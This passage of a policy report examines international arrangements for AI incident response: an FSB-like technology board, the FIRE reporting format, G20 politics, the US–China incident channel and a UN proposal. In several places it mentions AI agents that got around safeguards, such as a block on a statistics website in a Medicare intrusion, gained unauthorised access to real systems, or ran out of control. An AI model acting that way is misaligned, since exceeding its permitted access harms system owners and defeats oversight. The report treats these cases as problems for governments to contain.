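The red phone is the most relevant idea, though the original is an imperfect model. The Washington–Moscow hotline opened in 1963 and carried written messages between two governments that each controlled their own weapons. Written messages would suit AI incidents too, since details such as network addresses are awkward to dictate by telephone. But the G20 has 21 members, and connecting every pair would take 210 lines, so in practice they would need a shared directory or a central office. The line would also have to reach developers, because the government that answers may know nothing about the incident.

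### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors gave the Financial Stability Forum, the predecessor of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), its first mandate in February 1999 (FSB, *Charter of the Financial Stability Board*, 2012). In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 leaders agreed to relaunch the forum as the FSB, with more members and a broader mandate. They endorsed the FSB's charter that September (FSB, 2009).

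Canada could take the same route by starting with a few allies and admitting others later. But the forum had existed for nine years without preventing the 2008 crisis, and China joined only when the G20 enlarged it.

The FSB now brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions and the bodies that write financial standards. It has a secretariat in Basel, Switzerland, and consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups. Its decisions are not binding, and it does not have the large staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Trade Organization's power to make enforceable agreements.

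The Financial Stability Board (FSB) gets its influence from its members. The officials who agree on a standard in Basel are often the same people who supervise banks at home, so they can put it into practice there. The FSB then checks which countries have done so and publishes the results. In October 2025 its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that the FSB would shift from developing policy to monitoring and helping with implementation (FSB, 2025). A technology stability board could use the same method by publishing a yearly list of members whose contact points had failed to answer a test message at night.

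The FSB's standards also call for a crisis-management group for each of the largest international banks. The group includes supervisors, central banks and finance ministries from the bank's home country and from the main foreign countries where it operates. Its members plan how they would close or rescue the bank and what they would tell one another. The home authorities lead the group and keep the final decision. When Credit Suisse was close to failure in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead of using the plan they had prepared for winding it down.

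These groups are probably the most useful part of the FSB's system to copy. The US government could lead a group for OpenAI that included Australia and other countries where many people use its models. OpenAI's security team would then have known an Australian official to call in August, instead of having to look for a public mailbox. Few developers build advanced AI systems, so governments would need only a few groups. However, an agent can break into a system in a country where its developer has hardly any customers. That country would not have a seat in the group, so governments would still need a directory that covered every country. There is no public sign that Canada has proposed either the groups or a directory.

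### FIRE, a common format for incident reports

In April 2025 the FSB published a standard format that banks and other financial firms can use to report operational failures and cyber attacks to the authorities. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 pieces of information, 48 of them essential at some stage and 39 optional. A firm sends an initial report, intermediate updates and a final report.

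FIRE is better suited to emergencies than the OECD's form for AI incidents. It has fields for the incident's current status, how the firm discovered it, when the firm expects to resolve it and what has changed since the last report. The OECD form has none of these. Under FIRE, firms report causes and lessons at the end, when they are more likely to know them. FIRE also comes in a machine-readable version, so an authority could combine reports from several banks and notice that the same fault had affected all of them.

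Officials and companies developed FIRE over 18 months. They first checked which items had enough support, then held several rounds of workshops on the difficult ones and tested the result on different types of incident. An AI version could take less time because it would reuse much of FIRE.

But FIRE sets no deadlines and does not specify which incidents firms must report or how to contain them. The FSB doesn't collect the reports, and each national authority decides whether to adopt all of the format, part of it or none. If OpenAI had used FIRE for the Medicare intrusion, its email would have been clearer, but it could still have arrived on day 83. A common format is useful mainly because it makes reporting duties easier to comply with once governments have created them.

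A bank can also require its suppliers to use FIRE when they report incidents that affect the services it buys. A bank that uses AI agents could write FIRE and a reporting deadline into its contract with the developer, without waiting for any government. Such contracts would protect the developer's customers but not outsiders whose systems the agents enter.

### Where the banking comparison holds and where it fails

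Large banks and AI developers differ once something goes wrong, but they share important features. A few companies serve many countries, a failure can spread across borders within hours, and the home government has more control over the company than the governments of the countries harmed do.

| What responders must do | Failing international bank | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what is happening | Supervisors inspect the bank and receive regular figures from it | The developer holds the logs and largely decides what to share |
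| Decide who is in charge | The law names an authority in advance | Many countries have no single authority |
| Stop the damage | The authority can restrict the bank's business, replace its managers or close it | Few governments have a routine power to suspend a model |
| Provide help | The central bank can lend money | The most useful experts work for the developer |
| Act in time | Officials can often use a weekend, when markets are closed | An agent can spread at any hour |

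The third row shows the most serious problem for Canada's plan. The FSB can work without powers of its own because its members have extensive ones. If a technology stability board agreed that developers must stop a runaway agent within an hour of a warning, most of its members would have no domestic regulator that could enforce the rule. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having that power, but the largest developers are mostly American, and the US government used a special directive to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June.

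Banks also have reasons to cooperate that developers lack. They need a licence to operate, and in a crisis they may need the central bank's money. A developer that ignores a board risks its reputation, but a profitable company may accept that risk.

The FSB itself could cover part of the gap. On 31 August Bailey warned G20 finance ministers that the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He called on governments to support the safe release of models as a priority, and said the FSB was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026). He has since called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

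That mandate limits the FSB to finance. It could help its members warn one another about an agent attacking banks, but not about one attacking hospitals. Even for banks, the AI practices it published in June do not directly address the risks of the most advanced models, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). These gaps support Canada's case for a separate body.

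### The American presidency of 2026

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has used it to oppose the kind of institution Canada wants. On 1 September, as ministers met in North Carolina, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would ask the G20 not to create any new bodies for governing AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

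The ministers' statement mostly follows the American position. The ministers want each G20 member to write its own policies and keep national control over how it governs new technologies, though they leave room for "engagement in international discussions" (G20, 2026). The statement does not mention AI incidents, and it refers to emergency management only as one of the public services that AI could improve. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it would give entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026).

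Canada could still find two openings in what the ministers agreed. They want to share supply chain information voluntarily, including for "real-time disruption monitoring", and an AI agent that shut down a port would disrupt a supply chain. They also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, under which governments should apply existing rules where they can and write new ones only to fill gaps. A duty to warn a foreign government about an intrusion by an AI agent would fill a gap, because hardly any existing rules require such a warning.

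The American objection is stronger against testing models before release than against incident reports or a list of contact points. A board that tested models before release could delay American products, and foreign governments might use it to hold back American companies. The White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also argued that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand", as quoted in IPS Journal. That is a reason to be cautious about approving or banning models, but a poor reason to reject incident reports, which are one of the main ways governments learn how the technology fails. A list of contact points would not need a new institution, so Canada might get further with Washington if it asked for the list first.

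Relations between the two countries make any such request harder. Canada pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August, and in September President Trump called the growing demands for AI regulation the product of a conspiracy. His administration has also cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. It did not invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to the leaders' summit, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale la summitul* (2026). Given these decisions, the administration is unlikely to welcome a new institution.

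There was no summit text as of 4 December because the leaders will not meet in Miami until 14 and 15 December. *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (Осколкова, 2026) reports that negotiators were still arguing about American tariffs and had scheduled the last round of talks on the declaration for 11 and 12 December. It would be surprising if the declaration included a commitment on AI incidents.

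### The British plan for 2027

Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and is much more sympathetic. It originally planned to focus on economic growth, and the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, published in November 2025, didn't mention AI. But on 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI "at the heart" of the presidency. He wants the G20 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

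Burnham pointed to the small working groups that the G20 set up during the 2008 financial crisis. The groups agreed on principles that each country then carried out itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). This approach is close to the FSB's but doesn't require a permanent body, so the United States may find it easier to accept.

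On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 agreement based on four principles, which Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul* lists:

- People should keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene when they malfunction.
- There should be transparency about the risks.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks.
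- Countries should find ways to gain the benefits of AI without ignoring its dangers.

The first principle covers containment in general terms. None of them, as reported, says who should warn whom or how quickly.

Two days earlier, Britain's work and pensions ministry said that a cyberattack had led it to take services offline, according to Smout and Piper, in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*. Burnham told the committee there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers. Britain and Canada both reported AI-assisted attacks on government systems within about a week. There is no public evidence that the attacks are linked, but a network of contact points would be meant to check for such links.

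He also said the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. Officials can start meeting before then, as soon as the British presidency begins. Britain is well placed to run an early trial because it has an AI Security Institute and its central bank governor chairs the FSB. Willing members could also exchange emergency contact numbers without waiting for a formal G20 agreement.

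### The case for a body with one task

In *IPS Journal*, a former OECD chief of staff and G20 sherpa (a senior official who prepares the summits) argues that governments create useful institutions when they start with a specific problem. She says they should decide what an AI body has to do, then give it the expertise and money to do it. Her examples include the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to combat money laundering.

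Her proposed AI body would build on the proposal by Finland, Norway and other countries for an institution that sets standards and coordinates responses to dangerous systems. She would add compulsory risk registers and an emergency mechanism. She also wants independent technical experts, and cites the OECD's anti-bribery work, where members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so no government can block a critical report on its own. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer's home government from vetoing the findings of an investigation.

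The energy agency is her best example for incident response. Governments founded it about 13 months after the 1973 oil embargo began, and its members must keep emergency oil stocks that they can release together, so they have both a plan and the means to carry it out. An AI body could similarly keep a list of experts and computing capacity that members had promised to lend. But governments can order the release of oil from the stocks they require, while most of them could only ask a developer to lend its engineers.

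She acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that member countries would send officials with different responsibilities. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, works because its members have roughly the same responsibilities at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she writes that those ministries can't investigate or punish companies. One country might send a cyber security regulator to the new body's meetings and another a science adviser, and perhaps neither would have the authority to promise anything. This would be a serious problem for a body that sets safety standards, but less so for one that passes on warnings, because a contact point needs staff and telephone numbers more than legal powers.

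Another of her examples shows how fragile such bodies can be. She praises the OECD group that negotiated a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax in 2021, but writes that the effort unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States. An AI body would be at least as vulnerable to a US withdrawal, because so many of the main developers are American.

A new body could also add to the confusion it is meant to reduce. She complains that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". A duty officer who already has to choose between a cyber response team, an AI institute and a foreign ministry would have one more contact to consider. The board would help only if the existing bodies agreed to send urgent messages through it.

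Canada started with an institution it wanted to copy and has not yet said publicly which task the new board should take on first. Testing advanced models would require specialist staff, secure computers and the developers' consent, and it is the task the United States is most likely to resist. If Solomon wants something "very quickly", the red phone is a better place to start, because passing on warnings would cost far less and could begin with the few governments he calls allies.

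## Routes outside these forums: the US–China channel and the United Nations

Outside the OECD, the G7 and the G20, the United States and China have agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. About 20 countries led by Finland and Norway also want UN members to explore a new international institution. The US–China line would connect the home governments of most leading developers, but it would not help a third country whose hospitals an AI agent had disabled. A UN institution would give that country a say, but nearly 200 governments would first have to agree on what the institution should do.

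### What Washington and Beijing announced

American and Chinese officials discussed a "red phone" for AI emergencies at a meeting in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to US export controls. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They returned to the idea of an emergency line only in May 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems had alarmed both governments.

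President Trump visited Beijing that month, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two governments held the first round in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The White House announced the incident channel on 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the American text refers to "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The next exchange is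 due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but oddly the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing. In a dispute, though, an official who didn't want to report an incident could argue that an ordinary AI agent is not a superintelligence, unless the two governments had a shared written definition.

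The announcement left out most of what an official would need to use the channel. As the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a message, or what information a message should contain. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had described a proposal for incidents that threaten national security. An agent that read files on a statistics website would probably fall below that threshold.

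On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such warnings would work when the developer finds the problem first, but in the Hugging Face attack the victim found it first. The channel should therefore also let one government ask whether a company in the other country is involved.

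It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade negotiations led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Three days before then, an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the talks as planned for November. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no public detail about the channel. Even the understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

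Placing the talks within the trade negotiations has a clear advantage because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have their presidents' attention. But this also exposes the channel to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Export controls had already derailed the 2024 talks in Switzerland.

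### Proposals for how the channel should work

The most developed proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published after the Beijing summit, sets out its provisional recommendations. The paper proposes a voluntary channel for events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed, such as a malfunctioning autonomous system or stolen model weights spreading across global networks. The channel would not cover slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, or attacks that clearly come from the other government.

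Officials should use the channel until they have strong evidence that the other government acted deliberately. Excluding hostile acts would keep accusations out of the channel, but in the first hours of an attack, when a call could do most to prevent a dangerous mistake, nobody may know who is behind it.

In one arrangement that Karson and Koh describe, the US State Department would run the American end of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with leading AI developers. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. The Cyberspace Administration could lead instead, which would get messages to technical staff sooner. Treasury and trade officials can negotiate the channel, but they would need these technical offices to interpret a message about an AI agent.

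Two other proposals show how much remains open. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, sets numerical triggers. The other is a commentary based on conversations with people close to the talks, published by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to Chinese state television.

| | Karson and Koh | *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | 玉渊谭天 |
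|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | Models that escape or get out of control; other major risks still to be defined |
| Deadline | None specified | 48 hours | Needed, but no length given |
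| Message | Technical facts, without blaming anyone | Description of the model, type of failure, containment status, effects and next steps | For the two sides to agree |
| If a side stays silent | No penalty | No penalty | Some consequence |

The numerical triggers are easy to apply but poorly suited to emergencies. An AI fault that costs an American retailer $200,000 hardly concerns Beijing, and 48 hours is far too long if an agent is still spreading. Like California's law, the triggers also do not cover a stolen model that nobody has used yet. Karson and Koh's definition could cover the theft itself, but officials might disagree about what counts as a large-scale response.

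The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also disagree about the threshold for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare intrusion had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

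The two governments could use both thresholds. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working. Officials could report minor intrusions in those exchanges and send urgent alerts only for serious cases. The routine messages would also reduce false signals, because staff who know what an ordinary report looks like are less likely to misread an unusual one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for a habit of talking before a crisis starts.

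To prevent misunderstanding, Karson and Koh also propose technically trained staff, a standard template and a ban on using the channel to assign blame. They suggest adapting existing formats such as the OECD's reporting form, which would need extra fields for emergencies. A government could misuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. Staff can't rule this out, but if a message includes network addresses and times, they can check those details.

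The Chinese commentary's call for consequences addresses a real weakness, since either side could ignore a voluntary channel. But neither government is likely to accept a penalty at the other's request, and insisting on one could delay the channel for years.

Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that such rules matter but don't want to wait for them. Their argument is better, because a government that suspects a foreign agent can ask about it through the channel regardless of its own reporting laws. However, it can't send a warning about an incident that its developers haven't reported to it. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could move first on cooperation with China, although the state's AI law doesn't provide for sending incident reports abroad.

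### What happened to earlier hotlines

The American–Soviet hotline is the obvious precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and in August 1963 the two governments opened a direct teleprinter link. They first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. An AI channel would similarly let each government explain an alarming event before the other draws its own conclusion.

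The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, are a better model for daily work. They exchange routine notifications, such as notices of missile launches. Under New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The two governments added cyber incidents to the centres' work in 2013, and the Obama administration used that channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. This shows that officials will use an existing channel for a new kind of threat, though a warning can't make the other government stop.

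A State Department official directs the American centre, and a senior military officer is the deputy director. Karson and Koh suggest that an AI version could have a State Department director and a deputy from CAISI.

The lines between Washington and Beijing have a much worse record. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have their own telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice. China left that link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

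These failures were probably political rather than technical, and they happened when China was angry with the United States. An American AI agent that disabled a Chinese hospital could provoke the same reaction. Karson and Koh want civilian offices to run the channel because military contacts are especially vulnerable to such disputes. Civilian offices may help less than they hope, since the calls in 1999 and 2001 were not on the military line. Frequent routine messages seem a stronger protection, because an office that answers every week would have to choose to stop.

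Military contacts have recently improved. Officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But relations between the two presidents were unusually warm, and the channel will need to keep working after one of them leaves office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

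### The Finnish–Norwegian statement and the Security Council

The Finnish–Norwegian group issued its statement on 22 September during the UN General Assembly, three days before the White House announced the US–China channel. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey were among the signatories. The statement refers to recent AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

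A capability threshold is a level of skill, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help. If reaching a threshold prompted governments to meet, they could do so before a model had harmed anyone, which is earlier than most incident reporting rules would involve them. But developers currently do most of the measuring, and verifying their results would require outside access to models, which both the United States and China have reasons to resist.

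Thresholds would also miss many incidents. The agent in the Medicare case only had to get around a block on a statistics website, which may not have required any new capability. The statement's separate call for systems to share reports of serious safety incidents would have been more useful to Australia. Convening states is also a slow way to pass on an urgent warning, because each government has to find a representative and agree on a position.

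The next day, the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI with the heads of leading AI companies and the researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to IPS Journal, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, apart from the member countries' representatives. Nobody spoke for civil society. Many Council members said that its work should not interfere with that of other UN agencies, which suggests that they did not see the Council as the main body for AI policy.

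In an emergency, the UN Security Council can meet at any hour and adopt decisions that bind all UN members. A country that suffers an attack can bring it to the Council and ask to speak even if it is not one of the 15 members, though it would have no vote. But the United States and China could each veto an order to suspend a model made by one of its own developers. The Council would therefore be most useful when both countries wanted the same thing, such as stopping a criminal group from running a stolen model.

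The US government had in effect turned down the Finnish–Norwegian idea on the day the statement came out, when Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. In Shenzhen in November he again opposed "globalist regulation" but said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report relayed in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

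Trump objects mainly to international control of AI. His government evidently doesn't object to exchanging warnings, since it agreed to do so with China three days after his UN speech. A UN proposal limited to forwarding messages would have a better chance than one that also sets standards and verifies compliance, although the US also opposes new AI bodies in the G20.

### Choosing between speed and a seat for every country

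Karson and Koh prefer a two-country channel because the United States and China lead in advanced AI, and fewer participants mean fewer competing agendas. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. If so, adding other countries now could put even a modest channel at risk.

The US–China channel would not have helped in the two best-documented cases of 2026, because neither the Medicare intrusion nor the Hugging Face attack involved China. Its main purpose is to stop a nuclear power from mistaking an accident for an attack. That would justify the effort even if the channel never helped a victim, but other countries should not rely on it for their own protection.

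Suppose a Chinese developer's AI agent shuts down a port in Indonesia. China might warn the United States so that American ports could defend themselves, while Indonesian officials were still looking for a fault in their own software. Nothing published so far would require either government to tell Indonesia. If the two governments agreed to keep their messages confidential, they might even feel obliged to withhold the warning from Indonesia.

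The simplest remedy is a forwarding rule. Whenever a message on the US–China channel concerned an incident that had affected or might soon affect a third country, the developer's home government would have to send that country a short notification, without technical secrets. Neither power would have to admit anyone else to the channel. They might still refuse the rule, because a notification could reveal a weakness in a leading model or embarrass a national company. Karson and Koh leave room for broader participation later, and Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice, so the idea has at least some support on both sides.

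A universal system can still work quickly once it is set up. The IAEA can forward a nuclear notification to all its members at once because nobody has to vote on it. Universal bodies lose time when members have to negotiate rules, as they did for the UN's cyber directory, or agree on a joint response. It would therefore make sense for a UN office to hold an AI contact list and forward warnings to every country, while the developer's home government and the affected states decide on containment among themselves.

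That system would still depend on warnings from the United States and China. They could begin with the bilateral channel, add the forwarding rule, and later send the same short notification to a central office. Until they do, countries such as Indonesia would be wise to arrange contact points directly with both governments and with the main developers.
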